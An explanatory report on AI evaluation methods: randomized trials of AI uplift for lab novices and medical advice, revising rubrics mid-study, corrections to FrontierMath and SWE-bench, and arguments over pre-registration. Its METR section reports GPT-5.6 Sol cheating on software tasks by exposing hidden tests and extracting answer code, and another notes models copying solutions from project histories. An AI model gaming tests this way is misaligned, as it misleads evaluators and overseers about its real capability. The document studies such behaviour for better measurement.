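The model group gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to whatever models three companies offered that summer, and it can't separate the effects of the newer models from those of the older ones.

The team also changed some of the criteria. On the second day, it added an easier standard for the first task, measuring small volumes of liquid, because too few people were passing and nobody could move on without passing. After the laboratory work ended, it cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth, because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original target. The researchers still did not know who was in which group, so they could not have picked the new threshold to favour one group. They registered the detailed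 analysis plan after the trial had started but before they learned the group assignments.

### A trial of medical advice

Trials with people can be much cheaper when the task is short. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults through an online platform and paid them £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. Each person read up to two medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They then chose what to do on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice.

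Three groups each had to consult a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Tested alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of people using the models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). People using the models chose the right course of action no more than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

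The analysis treats all 600 responses in a group as independent, although most people gave two. Even if each person's two responses were perfectly correlated, the standard error would grow by only about 41%, and the difference for conditions would remain clearly significant. The null result for the choice of action is less precise. With 600 independent responses per group and accuracy around 43%, the trial had 80% power to detect a difference of about 8 points, so it could easily have missed a benefit of 3 or 4 points.

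Bean and colleagues ran three small pilots, then revised the instructions and rewrote the scenarios to address the reader as "you". They had registered a plan for exactly 300 people per group with two responses each, but departed from it because a technical fault stopped two of the models from answering and they had to replace 98 participants. They instead collected 600 responses per group, with no more than two from each person. Replacing people whose chatbot had failed probably favoured the models, if it had any effect, because people in ordinary use get no help from a chatbot that doesn't answer.

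### Why testing the model alone was not enough

The models alone received the full text of each scenario, whereas in the trial they knew only what the participants told them. The relevant conditions got lost in two places:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
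| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss came partly from first messages that left out important details, which Bean and colleagues found in 16 of the 30 conversations they read closely. The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were hardly better at picking out the right ones.

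Bean and colleagues added the tests of models alone after registering the trial. The gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance or a favourable choice of analysis, but the scoring may exaggerate it. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a model that lists several conditions has an advantage over a person who lists one or two.

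Two common substitutes for human participants also failed to predict the results. The models answered 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, and sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores varied much less.

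The simulated scores were weakly related to people's choices of action across scenarios, and the researchers report no relationship for conditions. These estimates are very imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model. For two of the three models, the intervals for conditions are also consistent with a moderate relationship in either direction. The simulations clearly overestimated how well people would do, but ten scenarios are too few to show that simulations can't predict which situations will cause the most trouble.

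### What a trial should register and claim

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. It recommends that researchers register one primary outcome, the minimum detectable effect and the smallest effect that would matter in practice. It also recommends that they set the scoring criteria in advance, report what they changed after the pilot, and set numerical limits at which they will pause or stop the trial.

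The registration should also explain how the AI is supposed to help and how this might fail. For a medical chatbot, the team could predict that users will leave out symptoms or overlook a correct suggestion, and register a way to count each failure in the transcripts. If the trial finds no effect, the team could then run a planned test of whether these failures explain it.

According to the guidelines, researchers should also keep the model version fixed. Hong and colleagues did not. A fixed version makes the result easier to interpret. But if the question is what novices could achieve with the best models on the market, freezing the models in June would have made the trial less realistic by August. A team that allows updates can at least register the rule for adding models and record which models each participant used.

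The guidelines include a template for stating a result, which covers the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the effect and its interval, the comparison and the period. For Hong and colleagues' trial, it might read: among novices in the Boston area, access to mid-2025 language models as well as the internet changed the rate of completing three laboratory tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval about −10 to 7) over eight weeks, compared with the internet alone. Any claim about other people, tasks or models would need more evidence. This wording makes the result hard to mistake for proof that AI gives novices no help.

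For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05. This would reduce false positives but require about 70% more participants for a two-sided test with 80% power. If the team can't recruit more people, the stricter threshold makes false negatives more likely. In a safety trial, a false negative may be the more dangerous error, because a company could release a model that helps people cause harm. The guidelines have not yet had a pilot or a systematic review by the research community, and the paper acknowledges that nobody knows whether following them improves research.

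### How quickly the results age

A trial can show whether access to a model changes what people decide or manage to do, which scores for the model's answers cannot establish. But it shows this only for the models and users studied at the time. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, almost 16 months later. For Hong and colleagues, the gap was about six months, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls their result a snapshot of mid-2025 capabilities.

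The comparison group changes too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, so people who are supposed to work without it may use it anyway. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network, and only four of the 76 people in the internet group reported using any. As AI becomes part of ordinary search, a group without AI will resemble real internet users less and less.

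Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who had worked on such trials. The remedies they describe include infrastructure that tracks versions and shared libraries of standard tasks. Both would make a trial easier to repeat with a new model.

Researchers may also be able to use an earlier trial to partly estimate a new model's effect without running another. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) proposes a method for systems that make predictions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. The method assumes that the outcome would be the same where the new model makes the same prediction as a model in the trial, and at least as good where the new model is right and the old one was wrong. These assumptions give upper and lower limits for the new model's effect. The method would be hard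 to apply to a chatbot, because two models almost never produce the same conversation.

Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial at the same size might not reveal much progress either. After learning the results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that 11% of people with models would complete the core tasks in 2030. If the baseline stayed at 6.6%, a trial with 76 people per group would have at most a one-in-four chance of detecting that difference. For cell culture, where about 55% of novices succeed without models, a trial of the same size would have 80% power to detect a rise to about 77%. But growing cells is only one step towards making a virus, so it would be a less important primary outcome than completing the core tasks.

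## Changing a rubric or scoring rule after seeing results

Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success after their laboratory work had ended, but before they knew which participants had used language models. Teams that score model answers often face a similar decision when they find partway through that the rubric fails good answers or misses an unexpected fault. They can follow their plan and report a score they no longer believe, or they can change the rubric, but then readers need some way to tell that they didn't pick the new version for its result.

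### Why criteria change during grading

People often can't say what a good output looks like until they have read some. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) reports this from a test of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks. A language model suggests criteria and writes several checks for each, either as code or as a prompt for a judge model. The user marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

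Nine practitioners with experience building products on language models used the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. They checked how well GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. Another couldn't decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike". One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

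Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before grading some outputs. The study is good evidence for reading answers before fixing a rubric, but weaker evidence that criteria never settle, because its nine participants spent less than an hour on a task that most of them had not chosen. The researchers doubted that more time would have ended the drift, since participants were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs.

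That adaptation can also lower the standard. Someone who changes "all proper nouns" to "most" may have noticed that the original rule was too strict, or may have got used to a model that keeps breaking it. In a comparison of two prompts, the looser rule would help whichever prompt's outputs break the original rule more often.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) summarises later experiments on which edits improve a rubric. Huynh and colleagues found that examples, added context and a separate call to the judge for each criterion tend to increase judges' agreement with people, while more complex rubrics tend to reduce it. Sharma and colleagues also found that concrete examples helped, but that agreement with people fell when a language model had elaborated the criteria. A pilot is the best place to try such edits, because the team does not yet have a comparison that the edits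 could influence.

### Three kinds of revision

A revision can repair an error, clarify the wording or change what the rubric measures. Suppose the chatbot company's rubric marks an answer as harmful if following it could injure the user:

| Revision | Example | Expert labels made earlier | Earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing an error | The judge's reference sheet gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for adults as 400 mg instead of 4,000 mg | Valid, unless the experts relied on the sheet | Wrong wherever the sheet affected the verdict |
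| Clarifying the wording | The rubric doesn't say whether an adult dose is harmful if the user has not given an age | Uncertain for answers of this kind, valid for the rest | Comparable after re-scoring |
| Changing what the rubric measures | The company decides to count missing warnings as harm | Valid only for the old measure | Valid only for the old measure |

Correcting an error is the easiest change to justify, because the company can point to something outside the study, such as the drug's official label. To clarify the rubric, the company has to decide what its author meant without that kind of proof, and may change what the rubric measures without noticing. It could check by showing the author some answers whose verdicts would change, without revealing which prompt produced them, and asking whether the old verdicts were mistakes under the rubric as originally intended. If they weren't,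 the company has changed what it measures. Removing IatroBench's gating question would do this, because answers that only refer the patient elsewhere could then count as serious omissions.

Some grading errors only appear to come from unclear wording. One medical criterion that Han and Kim used passes an answer only if it doesn't ask the user follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that an answer containing only questions should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. Rewording the instruction to prevent this reversed verdict would be a repair, because the criterion's meaning was already clear.

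### What a late change costs

If the company's experts have already labelled 850 answers per prompt when it decides to count missing warnings, the experts have to read all 1,700 answers again. At six minutes each, this takes one expert 170 hours. If a clarification affects only one answer in ten, rereading those answers would take about 17 hours, plus the time to find them. The company also has to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity again.

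Rechecking only the disappointing results can create a difference where none exists. Suppose a company compares an old prompt with a new one, and experts mark 40 of 1,000 answers as harmful under each. In each set, 10 of those 40 marks are mistakes. If the company rechecks only the new prompt's answers, the new prompt's harmful rate falls from 4% to 3% while the old prompt's stays at 4%. The corrections are accurate, but the new prompt looks better only because the company didn't recheck the old prompt's answers.

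Choosing among versions of a rubric by their results is a specification search. If the company tested five independent versions at the 5% level, its chance of at least one false positive would be about 23%. The real chance is lower because versions of the same rubric score most answers the same way. If the test statistics have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the chance is about 18%. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 10%, which is still double the rate for a single test. The company could avoid this increase by registering all five versions and applying a Bonferroni correction.

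### Clearer rubrics without closer agreement with people

Han and Kim tested a procedure that uses disagreement among judges to decide which parts of a rubric need work, which might seem safer because nobody has to look at the study's result. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric into separate clauses. Five judges apply each clause to a development set of items, and the editor rewrites the clauses on which pairs of judges disagree most often. It edits no more than half of the clauses for each quality being scored, and never more than five. It receives the disputed items and the judges' reasons, but no human labels.

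The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored 400 news summaries from SummEval, 1,000 items from HealthBench's medical conversations and 360 dialogue replies from USR Topical-Chat, all of which people had already labelled. A fifth of each set was used for development and the rest for evaluation, and no source text appeared in both parts.

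Han and Kim compared six versions of each rubric, using 129,770 requests to the judges, which cost about $237. The most informative control applied the same editing procedure to an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected. If any edit by a language model made judges agree more, agreement would rise in this control.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha and the combined judges' agreement with people for each version and dataset. Krippendorff's alpha can be read like kappa but covers more than two raters. Agreement with people is measured by rank correlation for SummEval and USR, and by macro F1 for HealthBench. Macro F1 is an accuracy score that gives both verdicts equal weight.

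| Rubric | SummEval: judges / people | HealthBench: judges / people | USR: judges / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 / 0.501 | 0.375 / 0.681 | 0.659 / 0.730 |
| Published judging method | 0.541 / 0.506 | 0.369 / 0.619 | 0.670 / 0.728 |
| Rewritten once as a whole | 0.570 / 0.501 | 0.389 / 0.689 | 0.647 / 0.732 |
| Split into clauses, no edits | 0.556 / 0.480 | 0.358 / 0.681 | 0.663 / 0.730 |
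| Contested clauses edited | 0.646 / 0.494 | 0.362 / 0.659 | 0.685 / 0.735 |
| Random other clauses edited | 0.572 / 0.516 | 0.359 / 0.665 | 0.678 / 0.748 |

On SummEval, editing the contested clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 over the original rubric (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092) and by 0.074 over the random-clause control. The judges' agreement with the human experts did not detectably change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021).

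The registered standard for an effect on agreement among judges was an increase of at least 0.05 with an interval that excluded zero, and neither of the other datasets met it. On USR the increase was 0.027. On HealthBench, agreement with physicians fell by 0.023, but the drop was not significant after correction for the nine primary tests. The HealthBench test was also weak because the editor changed only 5 of 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the evaluation items.

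On all three datasets, agreement with people was lower after editing the contested clauses than after editing random ones. The largest difference was −0.022, on SummEval, and its interval just reached zero. These results are a reason to be cautious about such edits, but they don't prove that the edits do harm.

The results make sense if the editor resolves an ambiguity in a way that people wouldn't. Suppose judges disagree about whether an adult dose is harmful when the user hasn't given an age, and the editor decides it is harmless. The judges will then agree with one another, but a clinician might still call the answer dangerous. Han and Kim suggest using judges' disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

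The study does not rule out a benefit from the edits. It compared people with the average score of five judges, which already cancels some of the individual judges' errors, so a team that uses a single judge might gain more from the same edits. The control clauses also had less disagreement to remove, because the procedure had already taken the most disputed clauses. Three of the five judges came from the same model family as the editor, which may have made its wording easier for them to follow.

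### One set of attempts, three time horizons

A scoring rule can matter more than any wording in a rubric. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol often cheated, for example by submitting code that revealed a task's hidden tests or by extracting source code that contained the answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software setup.

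METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | The length of task the model completes within the rules |
| Leave it out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | The length of task it completes when it isn't caught cheating |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | The length of task on which it gets a passing score by any means |

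Leaving out the cheating attempts resembles leaving out refusals in the first chatbot study. The remaining attempts are no longer a fair sample, and several of the long tasks most informative about a strong model have no data left. Counting cheating as success changes what the score measures, but may be right for someone who wants to know how often a model can defeat a set of tests.

The scoring rule also affects Sol's rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would appear far ahead. But METR's post gives the alternative figures only for Sol, so a fair comparison under the other rules would require re-scoring the other models' cheating attempts too.

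METR kept its standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, and published the alternatives beside it. Since the rule was already in place, METR had not chosen it to suit Sol's result. It still didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, partly because each depends on how much of the cheating METR detected. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had the right to approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

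### Correcting FrontierMath

Mathematicians reviewed every problem in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI reported that second reviews of a random subset found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, it reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

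The final count was higher still. The corrected version, released on 12 June 2026 and documented in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12. Unless the reviews defined errors differently, the earlier human reviewers must have missed most of them.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the new version were higher across the board, but the ranking of models stayed similar. This is what one would expect if the errors had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong. The old version was roughly right about which of two models was better at mathematics, but it underestimated how much of the benchmark a model could solve.

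Epoch AI added new scores for only a selection of notable models, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements. A chart that combines old scores for some models with new scores for later ones would make part of the correction look like progress in AI. Epoch AI has kept the old version online under a separate name, which makes this mistake easier to avoid.

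An earlier correction shows when re-scoring is enough. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found faults in two of the hardest problems in January 2026. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the models' saved answers. The other was in the problem statement, so the models had to be rerun on the corrected problem. Epoch AI reran only models that had scored above 10% on this tier. Leaving out the weaker models probably made little difference, since one problem out of 48 is worth about two percentage points, but those models had no chance to gain those points.

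### Two audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

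They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description. Other tests checked for features that the descriptions left out.

These 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without prior exposure, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. But OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions, which suggests that this material was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Removing the faulty problems would therefore not have made the scores trustworthy.

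OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It did not publish corrected scores, and the audit could not have supported a full correction because it covered only problems that o3 had trouble with. Auditing those problems is a good way to find tests that reject correct fixes, but it can miss tests that accept incorrect ones.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later audited SWE-bench Pro for both kinds of fault. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two groups disagreed most over tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

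A broken task doesn't always lower a model's score. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, more than the 66% to 73% that OpenAI considered sound. To reach that score, even a model that solved every sound task would have needed another 8 to 14 percentage points from broken ones. Some of those passes may have come from weak tests or copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after it found that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

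OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro but again published no corrected scores. The benchmark's faults can raise or lower a score, so readers can't assume that a correction would leave the ranking largely unchanged, as it did for FrontierMath. OpenAI also makes some of the models that these benchmarks rank, and it had seen their scores before it decided to abandon each benchmark. Its examples of faulty tests let outsiders check part of its reasoning, but a full set of scores on the sound tasks would have been better evidence.

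### How to revise a rubric late in a study

If the chatbot company finds a problem with its rubric during the main study, it should record the problem and stop scoring. It can then develop the new wording on answers that will not count in the main comparison. If no such answers are left, it can generate more from questions outside the study. Someone should mix the answers from the two prompts and remove anything that identifies the prompt, so that the people revising the rubric can't see which prompt a change would help. Clinicians should decide what an ambiguous clause means.

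The company should then record a dated amendment before it applies the new rubric to the study's answers. The amendment should give the old and new wording, the reason for the change and what the team had already seen. It should also state whether the change repairs an error, clarifies the wording or makes the rubric measure something new, and which version the team will use for the main conclusion. If the team has already compared the two prompts, an analysis with the new rubric is exploratory.

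Han and Kim's list of changes is a useful model, with the date, the change and the reason in each entry. When Claude Haiku 4.5 failed a preliminary check because it gave a good and a bad answer the same score, they relaxed the rule to allow one such tie. They described this as a relaxation made after the fact and confirmed that it would not have changed the result of any other earlier check. They did all this before the main evaluation began.

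Next, the company applies the new rubric to every answer under both prompts, including those the old rubric passed. If the fault was in a question rather than the rubric, the company has to run that question again under both prompts. Experts should relabel all the answers that the new wording could affect, selected by content rather than by whether the old verdict was convenient. The company should keep the old scores on file.

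The report should give both sets of results. Suppose the study has 1,139 answers per prompt:

| Rubric | Harmful answers, old prompt | Harmful answers, new prompt | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 (4.0%) | 31 (2.7%) | 0.08 |
| Revised | 52 (4.6%) | 30 (2.6%) | 0.01 |

Reporting both rows shows readers that significance depends on the revision, which may have changed as few as seven verdicts. The second row alone would make the evidence look fairly strong. The company can publish the answers whose verdicts changed so that others can judge whether the new verdicts are better.

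If the company corrects an obvious error in all the answers, it doesn't usually need a new study. If it changes what the rubric measures, or clarifies the rubric in a way that alters the conclusion, it should freeze the revised rubric and test it on new questions. Setting aside half of the original questions for this test would be a poor substitute, because with about 570 answers per prompt, the power to detect a fall from 4% to 2% would be only about 51%, compared with 80% for the full sample.

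The experts may notice another problem while reading the new answers. Unless it is a clear error, the company should keep the frozen rubric for this test and save any new criterion for the next study.

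## What researchers say for and against pre-registration

Registering a plan, recording amendments and retesting a revised rubric all take time, and many researchers doubt the effort is worthwhile. In interviews and published arguments, researchers explain why they adopt or avoid registration and what problems they expect. Measuring how much it improves results would require comparing registered studies with unregistered ones.

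### Six researchers try a protocol

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, watched six PhD students in machine learning use a registration form. In a 90-minute session, each student built a model to predict depression in teenagers from a school survey. They could choose among 12 outcomes, such as agreement with the statement "Life often seems meaningless", and 24 predictors, such as hours of television.

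The form has two parts. Before training a model, the researcher states the question, the outcome, the predictors, any changes to the data and the measure of success. After training, but before running the model on the test data, she records the final model, any earlier use of the test data and any changes to the first part. She should run the model on the test data only once, because if she keeps adjusting and retesting it, the accuracy she reports will be too high.

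Researchers need to choose the outcome and the measure early because that choice can make a hard problem look easy. Hofman and colleagues give an example from earlier work on predicting how often people repost a message on social media. One model predicted with almost 100% accuracy whether a message would get at least ten reposts, mainly because very few messages do. The same model explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

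The students found the first part of the form harder than the second. The interviewers had to remind several of them to commit to their variables before training. One student registered a plan to replace missing answers with the average and later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the plan even though the form allowed changes if they were recorded.

Five of the six participants saw benefits in pre-registration, and four said it discourages people from choosing outcomes or measures after seeing results. All six named at least one obstacle. Two mentioned the time it takes, one feared that it would limit creativity, another said that the best measure may become clear only late in a project, and two pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell whether a researcher followed the plan. One enthusiastic participant worried that the form would have ruled out an earlier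 discovery about transformer networks, then realised that this work had been exploratory and wouldn't have needed the form.

The interviewers also asked what the students would do if accuracy on the test data was disappointing. Three would have kept to the plan, but the other three described steps that would reuse the test data, such as changing the model's settings and retesting. They had just filled in a form meant to prevent this, so filling it in was not enough to teach them its purpose. One of these three was the only participant who saw no benefit in registration.

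Hofman and colleagues conclude that registration could prevent such errors if researchers follow it. The interviews are good evidence that trained researchers risk making them. But nobody did the task without the form, and the interviewers' reminders may have had as much effect as the form. Six volunteers from one university also can't show how common each obstacle is.

### The debate in language research

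Similar arguments had already begun in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned registration, and argued that it should become common. In their experience, it added little work because ethics applications and dataset descriptions already require much of the same information. Researchers worried about rivals taking their ideas could keep a registration private and use its time stamp to prove they had them first.

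They also recommended registered reports, because researchers don't have to rush and a null result can't prevent publication once reviewers have accepted the plan. They acknowledged that no plan covers every situation, that a dishonest researcher can register a study that is already finished, and that registration doesn't produce better theories.

In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) answered with a dialogue between two invented philosophers: Zeny, who supports pre-registration, and Socart, who opposes it. Søgaard and colleagues assume that reviewers must approve the plan, so some of Socart's objections apply mainly to registered reports.

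Socart worries mainly that registration favours safe ideas. For example, he says, researchers who explored what multilingual BERT, an early language model, could transfer from one language to another could hardly have known beforehand which similarities between languages would matter. If registered studies seem more trustworthy, supervisors may steer their students towards hypotheses likely to succeed. Zeny replies that exploratory work wouldn't need registration and that she would welcome more confirmatory research.

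Socart also expects researchers to explore their data before they register. Most studies in the field reuse existing datasets, so there is no clear point before which nobody has seen the data. Zeny points out that Socart has just complained that registration would stifle exploration. Socart answers that it would do so only if it were enforced, which he thinks is impractical. Without enforcement, he expects registration to create needless paperwork for everyone and delay the few researchers who are honest.

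Another objection is that a team could register an idea to claim it, discourage others from pursuing it and then never run the study. Private registration solves this problem, although other teams may then duplicate the work. A further objection is that researchers who have publicly committed to a hypothesis may try harder to find a significant result that supports it. This is plausible, but Søgaard and colleagues offer no data on whether it happens.

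Socart also doubts that registration would produce more useful negative results. One setting where a technique works is enough to show that it can help, but showing that it never helps would require testing every setting. This is true of such broad claims, though a useless technique can also pass in one setting by chance. The chatbot company only wants to know whether one prompt reduces harm on one model, so a narrow interval around zero would be a useful negative answer.

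Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring registration only for confirmatory research in areas where mistakes have serious consequences, such as medical or legal advice. They argue that measures against false positives also reduce the number of true findings. A stricter significance threshold does have this effect, but registering a test doesn't change its power. Registration would reduce the number of true findings only if it discouraged researchers from trying ideas, which is Socart's first worry.

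### When an experiment costs a dollar

Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, replaced people with language models in classic economics experiments. Vaccaro quotes a version by Horton, Filippas and Manning. They accept that registration helps when experiments are expensive, but write that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be."

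Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration necessary, because researchers can try configurations until one works without telling readers about the others. She notes that reanalysing existing studies also costs almost nothing, yet researchers widely endorse PROSPERO, a registry for reviews of published research. The comparison shows that researchers in another field saw the same danger, but not that the registry reduced it.

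Horton's objection is more convincing for his own purpose than for evaluation studies. He uses models to find ideas that researchers can later test on people, so the next experiment should reveal a false lead. But the chatbot company would act on its result directly. Its study also costs far more than a dollar, since its 1,700 expert labels take 170 hours.

In a later revision, Horton and his co-authors concede that researchers can "prompt hack" by trying many prompts and reporting the one they like. They suggest repeating the experiment with varied prompts and publishing the code. They varied the prompts in an experiment about whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Models told to hold right-wing views generally judged the increase fairer than those told to hold left-wing views, and this pattern held across several changes to the prompts. The main exception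 was that, with translated prompts, "liberals" found the increase slightly fairer than "moderates" did.

Such variations are useful, but a researcher can also choose which of them to report. Publishing the code doesn't prevent this. Vaccaro points out that the code lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't reveal earlier attempts, and that busy reviewers are unlikely to search for alternatives themselves. However, code lets a sceptic try wordings the original team never considered, which a registration can't do. At Horton's prices, 100 variations would cost $100 and take 50 minutes.

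### Which other replies succeed

The hardest objection to answer is that researchers can explore first and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro would have them disclose their pilot history and confirm that they have not begun collecting data. This makes a false statement riskier, but researchers may still leave out failed attempts, either deliberately or because they forgot them. One of Hofman and colleagues' participants suggested automatic, time-stamped logs, which would help with forgetfulness but wouldn't cover work done on another account. Data that nobody could have used before registration, such as new questions or answers from a model not yet released, give better protection.

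Others object that any single registered combination of model, prompt and settings is arbitrary. Vaccaro answers that researchers can register a set of combinations with a rule for combining the results. This works for broad claims about language models, as long as readers remember that the conclusion covers only that set. It can become expensive if experts have to label the answers, since six combinations with 850 labels each would take 510 hours. The chatbot company has less need to register a set because it plans to use one prompt with one model.

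The objection that registration favours significance tests is easier to answer, because a team can register an estimate with an interval, or a measure of predictive accuracy, just as well as a p-value. On the form that Hofman and colleagues tested, teams specify a measure of success and a baseline for comparison but no significance test.

Vaccaro only partly answers the objection about surprise findings. She notes that researchers may still report them if they label them exploratory, and can confirm them in a second registered study. The rules therefore allow surprise findings, but this does not protect them from reviewers who prefer registered work. *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research* (Besançon, Nosek and colleagues, 2024) summarises a panel discussion in which Miriah Meyer warned that registration could impose the values of hypothesis testing on design research,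 which develops through repeated changes. Another panelist, Tamarinde Haven, described a registration as "a plan, not a prison" and said that its use should be voluntary. If it is voluntary, Meyer's concern is much less serious.

Greg Francis, a psychology researcher quoted in the blog post *the value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020), raises a more basic objection when he asks what the point of registration is if no theory predicts the outcome. But even without a theory, the chatbot company can register how large a fall in harm would persuade it to adopt the new prompt. Registration then prevents the company from lowering this standard after a disappointing result.

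Pre-registration doesn't help if the measurement is poor. Gelman (2017) gave this as a reason for staying out of a project related to Bem's experiments on sensing the future. He accepted that registration improves researchers' incentives but wrote that incentives are no substitute for good measurements. Vaccaro's replies don't address this problem.

### When registration is worth the effort

Registration is most useful when a team will act on a confirmatory result or needs scarce expert time to get one. Suppose the team spends eight hours writing a registration for a study that needs 170 hours of expert labelling. If an hour of the team's time costs as much as an hour of an expert's, the registration pays for itself if it lowers the chance of repeating the labelling by about five percentage points. This estimate leaves out the benefit of avoiding a wrong decision.

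An engineer who tries 20 prompt wordings to stop a parser from failing has no claim for pre-registration to protect, and registering each attempt would take longer than making it. The same is true of early exploration, when the team doesn't yet know what to ask. In both cases, a simple log is enough, and it can later serve as the pilot history for a registered study.

The effort also depends on how detailed the registration is. *preregister everything* (2016), a post on a psychology lab's blog, describes registrations that range from a sample size and an exclusion rule to a full statistical model with planned graphs. The lab keeps its usual methods of analysis in a shared document so that nobody has to write them out each time. An evaluation team could do the same with its parser and its rules for invalid answers. Vaccaro acknowledges that a drawback will remain, because researchers may have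 to report an analysis they later recognise as second best.

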